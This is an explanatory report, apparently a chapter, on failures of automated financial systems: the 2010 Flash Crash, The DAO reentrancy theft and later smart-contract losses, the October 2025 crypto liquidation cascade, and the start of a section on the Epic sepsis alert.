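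Aldrich and colleagues tested the accusation against Sarao using the exchange's record of orders, which was timed to the thousandth of a second and included orders that never traded. They found many sell orders far above the market price in the hour before the crash, which fits what Sarao was doing. But on the days they studied, imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the market price had little or no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that the joint report's explanation fitted the data. They did not rule Sarao out, because some program may have been monitoring such imbalances and they could not see the programs' code. One of the researchers, Grundfest, is a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016).

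In their draft, Aldrich and colleagues also suggested a possible factor that is missing from the joint report's explanation. As the crash began, reports of SPY trades started to reach the market late, and the delay grew. When it reached 90 seconds, the system began to label such trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, and returned once they knew which prices were old. If so, the five-second pause contributed less to the recovery than the exchange says. The pause and the first late labels came so close together that their timing does not show which one led to the recovery, and the researchers called this part of their work "preliminary and tenuous".

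The large sale is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for when the fall began and roughly how many contracts lacked a long-term buyer. The evidence is less independent than it looks, because Kirilenko and Samadi had worked at the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their study, but Aldrich and colleagues reached a similar view from different data. The sale alone does not explain why shares traded at a penny, which also required dealers to withdraw and leave stub quotes behind. Sarao's part was probably small. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and according to the government's complaint, he switched off his spoofing program at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall.

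High message volume alone was not enough to cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared May 6, 2010, with August 9, 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. The market was under stress on both days, and the price followed a similar path for much of the afternoon, but there was no sudden collapse in 2011.

### Shared strategies in 2007 and a shared headline in 2013

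The Flash Crash combined a large sale, fast trading and the withdrawal of buyers. In the "quant quake" of August 2007, funds harmed each other without trading particularly fast and without any formal connection. These funds used statistical models to choose shares, buying those they expected to do well and selling borrowed shares of companies they expected to do badly. If the whole market rose or fell, their gains and losses would largely cancel out.

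Many of the models had picked similar shares to buy and to sell short. To close its positions, a fund has to sell the shares it owns and buy back the ones it sold short. This pushes the price of the first group down and the second up, so every fund with similar positions loses on both. Funds that trade with borrowed money may then have to reduce their own positions, which moves prices further. If a fund holds eight dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, a 2% loss on the shares costs it 16% of its own money.

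The economists Khandani and Lo, who reconstructed the episode in 2007, concluded that one or more large funds had been forced to sell in this way. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) summarise their account as one in which the losses spread to independently managed funds purely through prices. Khandani and Lo inferred the forced sale from its effects and did not identify the seller. Their strongest evidence is that the same strategies rebounded sharply on August 10, which would be odd if the companies had changed in value. Testing a model on past data could not have shown a fund how many others now held the same shares.

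On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Some trading programs read the same headlines and trade on them before a person could check the story. The Dow fell by more than 100 points within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the report. It is uncertain how much of the selling came from programs, since people saw the tweet too.

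Long before the tweet moved the whole market, people had sold a single company's shares on false news. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*.

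## How The DAO's smart contract lost money that nobody could stop leaving

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016, an attacker used a fault in the program to move about $60 million out of the fund. The fault was already public and the developers had written a fix, but they could not install it in the running program or switch the program off. Nobody had the power to cancel the transfers, whereas the exchanges had cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash.

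### From a small experiment to 15% of all ether

A blockchain is a record of transactions, with copies kept on many computers. Ethereum is a blockchain whose currency is ether. Its record also contains programs called smart contracts, and every computer that checks the record runs them and confirms that it gets the same result. In *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, Grimmelmann (2019) compares a simple smart contract to a vending machine, which hands over the sweets once the buyer has put in $1.50 and needs no court to enforce the deal. Nobody can edit a contract's code after a developer publishes it, although a contract can include a way to switch to new code.

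The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", came from Slock.it, a German company developing locks controlled through the blockchain. In *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned*, Jentzsch (2016) recounts how the company first wrote a simple crowdfunding contract for itself, then gave token buyers a vote on how it would use their money, and finally made the fund independent of the company. Anyone could buy tokens with ether, propose an investment and vote on other people's proposals. If a proposal passed, the contract would pay out the ether automatically.

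The sale opened on April 30, 2016. The fund had $100 million by May 15 (Lemmerman, 2016, *Lessons Learned from theDAO Project*) and about $150 million when the sale closed at the end of the month. It then held about 12 million ether, around 15% of all ether in existence. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) reports that Jentzsch, the lead developer, had expected to raise $5 million and later regretted not setting a cap.

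The code did not change as the fund grew to thirty times the expected size. The designer of Solidity, the programming language the developers used, had reviewed the code. According to Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016), the promoters said they assumed that the contract was secure because of "community verification and a private security audit". The extra money greatly increased the reward for finding a flaw that those checks had missed, without making the checks more thorough.

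### How the contract paid the same request again

An investor could not withdraw ether directly from The DAO. To leave, the investor had to "split" from the fund by creating a second contract with the same code, known as a child DAO, and moving a share of the ether into it. The code that handled a split first moved the ether, then paid the investor any dividends due, and finally set the investor's recorded balance to zero.

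Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares this to a cash machine that hands over the money before it updates the account. That order is harmless if the customer has to wait for the machine to finish. But on Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, which runs as soon as the payment arrives, before the paying contract has finished its task. When the attacker's program received the dividend payment, it requested the same split again. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, shows from the code that the contract then calculated the same amount as before because it had not yet updated the balance.

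Suppose that the attacker owns 10 ether in a fund of 1,000.

| Request | Balance on record, faulty order | Total moved, faulty order | Balance on record, correct order | Total moved, correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0 | 10 |

After 20 requests, the attacker's child DAO holds 200 ether, of which 190 belong to other investors. If the contract instead reduces the attacker's balance before paying, the second request transfers nothing.

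### Warnings before the attack

According to Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell, a colleague had warned about this type of fault as early as August 2014. Three weeks before the attack, Sirer and two other researchers called for a halt to The DAO's investments. Their paper (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016, *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"*) was mainly about voting. For example, investors who voted against a proposal could not leave until the vote was over, which gave people who disliked it a reason not to vote. Sirer wrote in 2026 that the attacker exploited some of the weaknesses the paper described. The attacker did exploit one, a way of following investors into their child DAOs, but the paper's list of concerns did not include the repeated payments that drained the fund.

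On June 10, *Smart Contract Security* (Reitwiessner, 2016), a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, gave a short example of that fault and the correct order of steps. A member of The DAO's forum then found the same fault in the code that paid The DAO's dividends. Slock.it wrote a fix within about a day, and on June 12 its co-founder Stephan Tual wrote that the problem was not putting "any DAO funds at risk today", according to ITPro's *Hacker makes off with $60 million in cryptocurrency*.

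The fund had not yet made any investments, so it had no dividends to steal. But the code for splitting also ran the dividend code, which called the recipient's program even when the dividend was zero. This let the attacker repeat the split, which moved the investors' own ether. Like Knight Capital after its first trading mistake in 2011, the developers had dealt with the problem where they saw it but had not worked out where else it could do harm.

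Their fix was also only a proposal. On June 14, three days before the attack, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that The DAO's 23,000 voting members would have to agree to it.

### Six hours of withdrawals and a 27-day wait

On June 17, ether began leaving the fund at about $8 million an hour. The attack stopped after about six hours, for reasons nobody has established. By then the attacker had taken about 3.6 million ether, or 30% of the fund. Estimates of the stolen ether's value range from $50 million to $60 million, partly because the price of ether fell from $20 to $15 on the news.

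The other investors could not escape by splitting off into a child DAO, because it would have the same fault and the attacker could follow them into it. The only way to protect the remaining money was to take it first. A group of volunteers prepared to use the same exploit, but on the first day one of them, Alex Van de Sande, lost the internet connection at home in Rio de Janeiro and missed the deadline for joining a suitable split. Four days later, somebody began draining the fund again. The group then asked for help from large investors, who donated tokens that let it move more ether with each request. It got 7.2 million ether out ahead of its rivals, according to Junion.

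The attacker could not yet spend the stolen ether because it was in a child DAO, whose rules kept it there for about 27 days, with further waits after that. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, considered this delay the reason the damage was not far worse in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016). The DAO's developers had not meant the delay as a defence against theft, and critics had wanted to remove it. A summary of the moratorium paper on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) recommended instant withdrawals so that investors could leave a fund they no longer trusted. If the developers had followed that advice without correcting the order of payment, the attacker would have had the ether the same day.

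### A change to the whole blockchain

Since nobody could change The DAO, the only option was to change Ethereum. On the day of the attack, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016) described a proposal to freeze the money. Miners, who ran the computers that added new transactions to the blockchain, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. Most of the community seemed to support the freeze, but shortly before it was due to begin, researchers found that attackers could use it to make miners do large amounts of unpaid work, so the developers dropped it.

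They then prepared a "hard fork", a change to the rules that the old software would not accept. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that the community would have to choose. In an informal poll that gave each ether one vote, 87% of votes were in favour. On July 20, the new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' contracts to a third one, where investors could collect refunds. The attacker's transactions stayed on the record. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that around 85% of miners adopted the new software.

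Some miners kept using the old rules, and their version of the blockchain became known as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the change now had the same amount on both blockchains. On Ethereum Classic, the attacker kept the 3.6 million ether, which was worth about $7 million at first. The split caused new losses, because a transaction from one blockchain was valid on the other. Someone who withdrew ether from an exchange could copy the transaction to Ethereum Classic and collect a second payment there. By 2026, Ethereum Classic was worth far less than 1% as much as Ethereum, according to Sirer.

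### Whether the code should have been final

The fund's written terms supported the attacker, stating that "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation" and that no description could override it. An open letter circulated on the mailing list nettime (2016) quoted this passage and argued that the attacker had merely used a feature of the contract. The letter's digital signature was invalid, so the attacker may not have written it. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) came close to the same view. The developers had published no separate specification of what the code should do, so there was no standard for judging its behaviour a mistake. The post suggested that the developers would have kept the money if the attacker had lost it through a similar slip.

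Supporters of the old blockchain were more concerned about the precedent. In their declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) argued that if a majority can reverse one transaction, no transaction is safe. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, argued more narrowly that a transaction can be final on the blockchain and still be a crime for the courts to deal with. Arvicco compared this to pushing a piano out of a window, which breaks no law of physics but can still send a person to prison if it kills someone. Arvicco also asked why this theft deserved a rescue when other thefts did not.

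Buterin answered that every theft from a smart contract involves a gap between what the code does and what people intended it to do. If only the code counted, taking money in a way the code allowed would never be theft. The law professor Adam Kolber argues in *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility* (2018) that the code was not the whole of the parties' agreement, but he takes no position on whether the rescue was right. Grimmelmann quotes Kolber's further point that people who agreed to follow Ethereum's code also agreed to the possibility of a hard fork. Grimmelmann adds that a program has a definite meaning only while the people who run it agree on the rules. After the split, "the Ethereum blockchain" in The DAO's terms could refer to either of two records, which showed different people owning the money.

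The argument about the fork is weaker than it seems, because someone can know that a majority can change the rules without agreeing that a particular change is fair. The appeal to intent is stronger, because investors had joined a fund that was supposed to vote on investments, and nobody had told them that a member could be paid twenty times over. But they had also accepted terms that gave the code precedence over any such description. Arvicco's position avoids this conflict, though it would have done little to help the investors, since a court would have had to find the attacker and could not have moved the ether without the attacker's private key.

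The rescue succeeded largely by luck. The fund held so much of Ethereum's currency that most people on the network had an interest in its fate, and the 27-day wait gave them time to act.

### The Parity freeze and the Compound payout

Parity Technologies, a company that wrote software for Ethereum, offered wallets that required several people to approve a payment. To save on fees, Parity put only a little code in each wallet and kept the rest in a shared contract, the library. After thieves stole about $30 million from an earlier version in July 2017, Parity published a corrected library but did not set an owner for it. On November 6, a user made themselves its owner and ran the command that destroyed it. The user said it was an accident and gained nothing from it.

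The wallets could not switch to another library, so a single command froze 587 of them, which held about 514,000 ether worth some $150 million. This was a correlated failure, which testing one wallet for longer would not have made less likely. As with The DAO, someone had suggested a remedy in advance. In August, an outside contributor had proposed setting the library's owner when it was published, but Parity regarded this as a convenience and left it for a later update. The wallets' owners asked for a change to Ethereum like the one in 2016, but the community did not agree to one, and the ether stayed frozen.

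Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, could change its code, but holders of its COMP token had to vote on each change, and the process took at least seven days. In September 2021, they approved an update to how Compound rewarded its users with COMP. The new code tested for "greater than" where it should have tested for "greater than or equal to", which let some users claim enormous rewards.

People noticed within hours. An emergency control could pause borrowing but not the rewards, and Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, announced that nobody could turn the rewards off before a vote. About $80 million of COMP was available to claim. A few days later, somebody used a public function to move more than $60 million from a reserve into the reward contract. Leshner asked users to return the money, and some did.

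The DAO's delay gave people time to respond because it applied to the stolen ether, while Compound's delay held up the correction as payments continued. Compound had a good reason for its delay, since a week's notice lets users leave before a harmful change takes effect, but the same notice period applied to an urgent repair. After the theft from The DAO, Hacking Distributed's *A Decentralized Escape Hatch for DAOs* (2016) discussed building a kill switch into smart contracts and acknowledged that this seems to conflict with their autonomy. A switch that can only stop payments gives its holder less power than one that can also redirect them, but the holder could still freeze everyone's money.

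### Balancer's years without a loss

On November 3, 2025, attackers took money from Balancer, a service for exchanging crypto tokens. The loss was about $128 million by early estimates. Several security firms had audited Balancer's contracts, and the version that failed had been in use since 2021.

Balancer holds tokens in shared pools and calculates prices from the amounts in each pool. Its code counted tokens in very small units and rounded some results down to a whole unit. In a pool with trillions of units, an error of less than one unit is negligible. But the attackers first traded until a pool had only a few units of one token. If the correct amount is 8.9 units and the code uses 8, the error is 10%. They then made dozens of tiny trades in a single transaction, each of which made the pool seem worth less than it was. This lowered the price of the pool's shares, so the attackers could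 get shares cheaply and exchange them for tokens at their real value.

Balancer's contracts had a pause function, but it worked only for a limited period after a pool's launch, and that period had ended for many older pools. The limit assured users that nobody could freeze their money forever, but it also meant that nobody could stop the pools that had run longest without a failure. Copies of the code on other blockchains had the same fault. The operators of one of these blockchains, Berachain, halted all of it to recover the money, much as Ethereum's users had changed their blockchain in 2016.

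Balancer's record was good evidence about ordinary trades. By the rule of three, a million of them without a loss would put the failure rate below 3 in a million. That bound did not cover the attackers, who chose a sequence of trades that no ordinary customer would make. A random trade had almost no chance of exposing the fault, either before or after they found it.

Years in use are still some evidence that a contract is secure. Anyone who can break a contract holding hundreds of millions of dollars stands to gain a lot, so if it survives for years, capable people have probably looked for faults and failed. But this is evidence only about the people who searched and the tools they had at the time. Sirer expects AI systems to find faults faster than people can fix them. If that is right, a contract that survived from 2021 to 2025 has not been tested against the attacks it now faces.

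Audits became standard practice after The DAO, according to Sirer, and they do find faults, but an attacker needs only one serious fault that the auditors missed. Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of error, but only for properties that somebody has written down. Buterin warned in 2016 that the list of properties needed to define fairness might be so long that it would contain mistakes too.

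On the day of the DAO attack, Buterin also advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into a contract until they had more experience and better tools. A cap limits the loss even if nobody knows where the fault is. If the fund had held the $5 million Jentzsch expected, an attacker who took the same 30% would have got $1.5 million. Raising the cap in steps would resemble a staged release, which exposes software faults when the conditions that trigger them arise, but a thief who has found a fault in a contract can keep quiet until the cap goes up.

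## How automatic selling fed on itself in the crypto crash of October 2025

On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened a new 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Crypto prices collapsed within half an hour, and by the end of the day exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of their customers' positions. It was the largest such event that the data firm CoinGlass had tracked, according to Fortune (2025). Most of the forced selling came from programs that followed the exchanges' published rules, unlike the thefts from The DAO and Balancer, which depended on mistakes in code.

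### Trading with ten times the money

Most of the positions were perpetual futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the price of a crypto asset and never expire. A trader deposits collateral and takes a position worth several times as much, which is called leverage. According to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026), some crypto exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the collateral, compared with about 10 to 15 times for stock index futures in Chicago.

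Chitra gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position that gains if the price rises. The table uses this example with an assumed purchase price of $120,000 per bitcoin.

| Bitcoin price | Change | Trader's loss | Collateral left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $114,000 | −5% | $500 | $500 |
| $109,200 | −9% | $900 | $100 |
| $108,000 | −10% | $1,000 | $0 |
| $105,600 | −12% | $1,200 | −$200 |

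The exchange closes, or liquidates, the position at $109,200, while $100 of collateral remains. If it finds a buyer above $108,000, the trader's collateral covers the loss. But if the price falls too fast or there are too few buyers, the exchange may get only $105,600. The loss is then $1,200, which is $200 more than the trader's $1,000 of collateral. Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover such shortfalls.

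### How one forced sale leads to another

To close the trader's position, the exchange has to sell at whatever price it can get. As in crypto lending, the sale lowers the price and can force other positions to close.

In a simple model of this feedback loop, each dollar of forced selling causes a further *b* dollars. First sales of *V* lead to *bV* more, which lead to *b²V* more, and so on. If *b* is less than 1, the total is

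*V* + *bV* + *b²V* + … = *V* / (1 − *b*)

With *b* = 0.5, initial sales of $100 million grow to a total of $200 million. With *b* = 0.9, they grow to $1 billion, and with *b* = 0.95, to $2 billion. If *b* is 1 or more, the selling continues until no positions are left to close or something else changes.

*b* depends on how far each dollar of selling lowers the price and on how many dollars of positions reach their limits as the price falls. Both can rise in a crash, since each sale moves the price further when buyers withdraw, and the falling price may reach a level where many traders have their limits. The value of *b* in a calm market is therefore a poor guide to its value in a crash. The selling program in the Flash Crash could speed up in a similar way.

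### What the forced sales on Hyperliquid showed

Hyperliquid is an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, where anyone can see each forced sale. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used this record to measure *b* during the crash. In the half hour after the tariff announcement, $100 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced about $20 million of further sales. That makes *b* about 0.2, compared with 0.03 the day before. When *b* is 0.2, all the further rounds of forced selling together add only a quarter to the initial sales.

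Garcia Seuma also compared the $644 million of forced sales in that half hour with the $733 million total over the following hours, which implies a *b* of about 0.12. This second estimate is probably too low because it counts every forced sale in that half hour as a first sale, although one forced sale can set off another within seconds.

The measurements support a feedback loop but not a runaway chain reaction, at least on this exchange. About 88% of the forced selling came in the first 30 minutes. The price fell past many traders' limits almost at once, and their forced sales then added modestly to the drop.

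Hyperliquid's design helped keep *b* low. Its backstop fund takes over some failing positions instead of selling them on the open market, and it absorbed 63% of the forced sales after the announcement. In the worst minute, the fund absorbed $576 million and only $64 million reached other traders. Garcia Seuma expects *b* to be higher on exchanges without such a fund.

The study also covers only one exchange, but prices are roughly the same on all exchanges, so forced selling on one can cause forced selling on the others. Suppose there were five equal exchanges, and each dollar of forced selling on one of them caused 15 cents of forced selling on every exchange, including itself. Measured on a single exchange, *b* would be 0.15, but for the whole market it would be 0.75, and total sales would reach four times the first sales. Garcia Seuma leaves measuring *b* for the whole market to future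 work.

Across seven crashes from 2022 to 2025, neither advance estimates of *b* nor the total amount of leverage predicted how severe a crash would be. A companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), found no warning sign strong enough to predict an individual crash. Severity seems to depend more on the size of the initial shock, how many traders' limits lie in the path of the falling price, and how many buyers leave.

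### The half hour after the announcement

Traders had been borrowing heavily. According to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025*, the annual cost of holding bets on rising prices had climbed from around 10% to nearly 30% by October 6. Trade tensions with China were also growing, and the S&P 500 lost 2.8% on October 10.

Trump posted the tariff threat at 4:50 p.m. Eastern time, after the American stock market had closed. Crypto markets never close, so they bore the full effect of the news (White 2025, *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*). Bitcoin fell by more than $10,000 in minutes. Amberdata's *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* puts the peak at 5:15 p.m., when exchanges closed $3.2 billion of positions in one minute.

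Buyers disappeared, as they had in the 2010 Flash Crash. White cites an estimate that the volume of offers near the market price fell by more than 80% on the major exchanges. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, the Cosmos token briefly dropped from $3.90 to $0.001. Binance explained in *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (Deep News, 2025) that sellers had run through the recent offers and reached very old ones, some from 2019. Those old offers had the same effect as the stub quotes in the Flash Crash. Crypto had no market-wide circuit breaker to pause trading while buyers returned.

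Many customers could not act in time. White reports that users of Coinbase, Kraken and Robinhood had trouble trading. Binance acknowledged delays in moving money between accounts, which kept some customers from adding collateral before the exchange closed their positions.

The $19 billion is the size of the liquidated positions, not what traders lost. In the example above, liquidation closes a $10,000 position, but the trader loses at most $1,000. The total is also uncertain. Amberdata counted $9.89 billion by 11 p.m. *How a Harvard grad helped make Hyperliquid the biggest new player* (Weiss and Schwartz, 2026) reports that CoinGlass attributed more than $10 billion to Hyperliquid and only $2.4 billion to Binance. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* instead lists Binance, OKX and Bybit as the exchanges with the most liquidations. Outsiders cannot tell which ranking is right, because Binance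 publishes its liquidations in less detail than Hyperliquid.

### A dollar token at 65 cents

Some traders on Binance used a token called USDe as collateral. The crypto project Ethena designed USDe to stay close to one dollar, but during the crash it fell to 65 cents on Binance, according to Bloomberg's *Third-Largest Stablecoin Briefly Loses Dollar Peg in Crypto Rout* (2025). Its price barely moved on Curve, another trading platform, The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reported. Ethena also kept exchanging the tokens for the assets backing them, paying out $2 billion in 24 hours, its founder said in Cami's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*.

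Binance priced the collateral from its own order book, so a shortage of buyers there made the token seem worth much less than it was. Suppose the trader in the example had deposited 1,000 USDe instead of $1,000, and bitcoin had fallen by 6%. After the $600 loss, the trader would have $400 left if each token counted as a dollar. At 65 cents per token, the deposit would be worth only $650, leaving $50 after the loss. Because that is below the $100 limit, Binance would close a position that was in no immediate danger.

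Two other tokens fell even further from their value. WBETH, which is backed by ether, dropped to about $431 on Binance, while ether never went below $3,435, according to 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*. Binance had announced days earlier that it would start valuing WBETH by the ether behind it. The change had evidently not taken effect, since Binance later compensated customers for liquidations caused by the token's fall.

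Using one exchange's prices normally causes little trouble because arbitrageurs keep them close to prices elsewhere. On October 10, failed trades and delayed withdrawals hindered them, and the price feed became inaccurate just when the liquidation program depended on it most. Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had used the three tokens as collateral. It then added the tokens' redemption value to its price calculation and set a minimum price for USDe, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

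### Closing the winners' positions

When an exchange cannot sell a failed position and its reserves cannot absorb the loss, it uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side. Perpetual futures have equal bets on each side, so if one trader has bet $10,000 on a rise, others have bet $10,000 on a fall. After a 12% drop, the winners should receive $1,200, but the loser deposited only $1,000. The exchange can close both sides at the price where the loser's collateral ran out, 10% below the start. The winners then receive $1,000 and gain nothing more if the price keeps falling.

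Hyperliquid first tries to sell a failing position on the market, then passes it to the backstop fund, and uses auto-deleveraging last, according to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion of positions between 5:16 and 5:27 p.m. on October 10. The public record contains nearly 35,000 auto-deleveraging trades, affecting more than 19,000 accounts.

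Like most exchanges, Hyperliquid ranks winning traders by their profit and leverage and closes positions starting from the top. Suppose it must recover $200 from two winners with profits of $1,000 and $3,000. Under this ranking, it can take the whole $200 from whichever trader ranks first. Under a proportional rule, it would take 5% of each trader's profit, or $50 and $150. Chitra proves that only the proportional rule is fair under certain definitions of fairness.

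Chitra also proves that no rule can fully protect an exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at the same time. Rules that cover losses quickly tend to take the most from the biggest winners, who are often the customers paying the most in fees. Growth makes this worse because, under fairly mild assumptions, the share of profit that the top winner can be sure of keeping shrinks towards zero as more traders join.

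Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to. News coverage of an earlier version of the estimate, such as Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*, gave a far higher figure because that version counted traders' collateral as well as their profits. Chitra and colleagues blame part of the excess on repeated auto-deleveraging, which exchanges had designed as a last resort to use once, but which Hyperliquid used in about 16 rounds within minutes. When they replayed the day's data with other methods, the excess fell to $3 million, assuming that traders would have behaved the same way.

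Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, question whether the winners lose anything. If the exchange closes a position at a fair market price, the trader loses the position but no money. They cite an analysis showing that Hyperliquid closed many winning positions near the day's lowest prices, so those traders did better than if they had held on through the recovery. The traders were lucky, since nobody knew at the time that prices would recover. Campbell and colleagues prefer to reduce the most leveraged positions first. They prove that this minimises the exchange's risk of further losses in the simplest case, where each position has its own collateral. This proof does not conflict with the one for the proportional rule, because the two rules have different aims.

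Auto-deleveraging can also drive away buyers when prices are falling. Market makers often own a crypto asset and hold an equal bet that its price will fall, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. When exchanges closed those bets, the firms still owned the assets but were no longer protected if prices fell, according to the news site cryptonewz (2026). A firm in that position has reason to sell its assets or stop offering to buy. Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* reports that the exchange BitMEX called this a feedback loop and considered it the main failure of the crash.

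Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, told Weiss and Schwartz that within an hour of being woken by an alarm, he was confident the platform had worked as intended. He also told The Defiant (2025) that it had no downtime and no unpaid debts. The public data broadly support Yan on solvency, but working as intended did not protect the platform's customers, much as Leveson argues that a reliable system can still be unsafe. The exchange had been operating for more than two years but had never before used auto-deleveraging across traders' pooled collateral, so its earlier record was little evidence of how the rule would perform in a crash this large.

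### The news, the leverage or the price feed

Star Xu, the chief executive of the rival exchange OKX, blamed Binance. According to Unchained, Xu argued that Binance had promoted USDe with high interest and accepted it as collateral on the same terms as safer dollar tokens. He argued that this encouraged customers to borrow against USDe repeatedly, and that when its price fell, it set off liquidations across the market.

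The severe fall in USDe came too late to have caused the crash. Binance's records show that the market reached its lowest prices at 5:20 to 5:21 p.m., and that USDe fell severely only after 5:36. Binance has an obvious interest in this account, but Hyperliquid's public record supports it, since most of the forced selling there was over by 5:20. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, also said that bitcoin reached its low before USDe fell, according to BeInCrypto. He put the gap at 30 minutes, though Binance's times suggest about 15.

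The price feed still did harm. Binance said about 75% of its liquidations came before its price indexes went wrong, according to cryptonewz (2026), so about a quarter came afterwards. Qureshi, who defended Binance against Xu, had earlier faulted the exchange for a badly built price feed that closed positions that should have stayed open. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations "far-fetched" in Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). That is a fair reply to the claim that Binance caused the crash, but the company also offered around $600 million in compensation.

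The tariff threat explains when the crash began, but not why the typical token lost about half its value or why the same token had very different prices on two exchanges. Leverage explains the forced selling, although Garcia Seuma's results suggest that the amount of leverage alone would not have shown how bad the crash would be. The *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, similarly calls the tariff announcement the "real spark" and lists high leverage and weaknesses at exchanges among the vulnerabilities it exposed. Most likely, the news started the fall, leverage and a lack of buyers made it much deeper, and Binance's price feed caused further losses for some of its customers once the worst was over.

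### Bids of zero in March 2020

Forced sales had failed in a different way on March 12, 2020, when markets were falling during the pandemic and ether lost around 40% of its value in a day. MakerDAO, a lending service on Ethereum, lent people Dai, a token meant to be worth $1, if they deposited ether as collateral. A loan of $100 required at least $150 of ether. If the ether's value fell below that, a smart contract auctioned it to recover the loan and a penalty, and the borrower kept the rest.

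The auctions relied on competing programs to push the price up. But so many people were trying to move money that day that the fee for getting a transaction onto the blockchain jumped. Many bidding programs kept offering their usual fees, and their bids got stuck. An auction could end ten minutes after the last bid, so a few bidders who paid the higher fees faced no competition and won about $8 million of ether with bids of zero. Some borrowers lost all their collateral, and MakerDAO had to sell new units of its own token to cover a shortfall of more than $5 million.

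The collateral had been worth more than the loans, so an auction with even two active bidders could have recovered most of the money. As in 2025, the fall in prices that triggered the forced sales also kept buyers away. MakerDAO lengthened its auctions and later replaced them with ones in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys. Ethereum's fees jumped again in October 2025, but the lending service Aave liquidated a record $180 million of collateral in an hour without human intervention, its founder, Stani Kulechov, told The Defiant.

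## How a sepsis alarm and Zillow's house buying failed outside the conditions they were tested in

The Epic Sepsis Model and Zillow Offers relied on predictions, which nobody could check until later, whereas the crypto exchanges' programs needed only an asset's current price. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous condition. The model had moved to new hospitals, and it did much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. Zillow Offers, which bought houses at prices based on an algorithm's forecasts, closed in November 2021 after losing hundreds of millions of dollars. The housing market was changing, and Zillow's own offers helped to determine which houses it ended up owning.

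### The sepsis score at Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems, which built a model that calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert if the score passes a level the hospital has chosen. Epic developed and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

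In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (about 7%). The team excluded scores calculated after a doctor had intervened, since a warning at that point is too late to help.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

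The team also counted alerts, using a level within the range that Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

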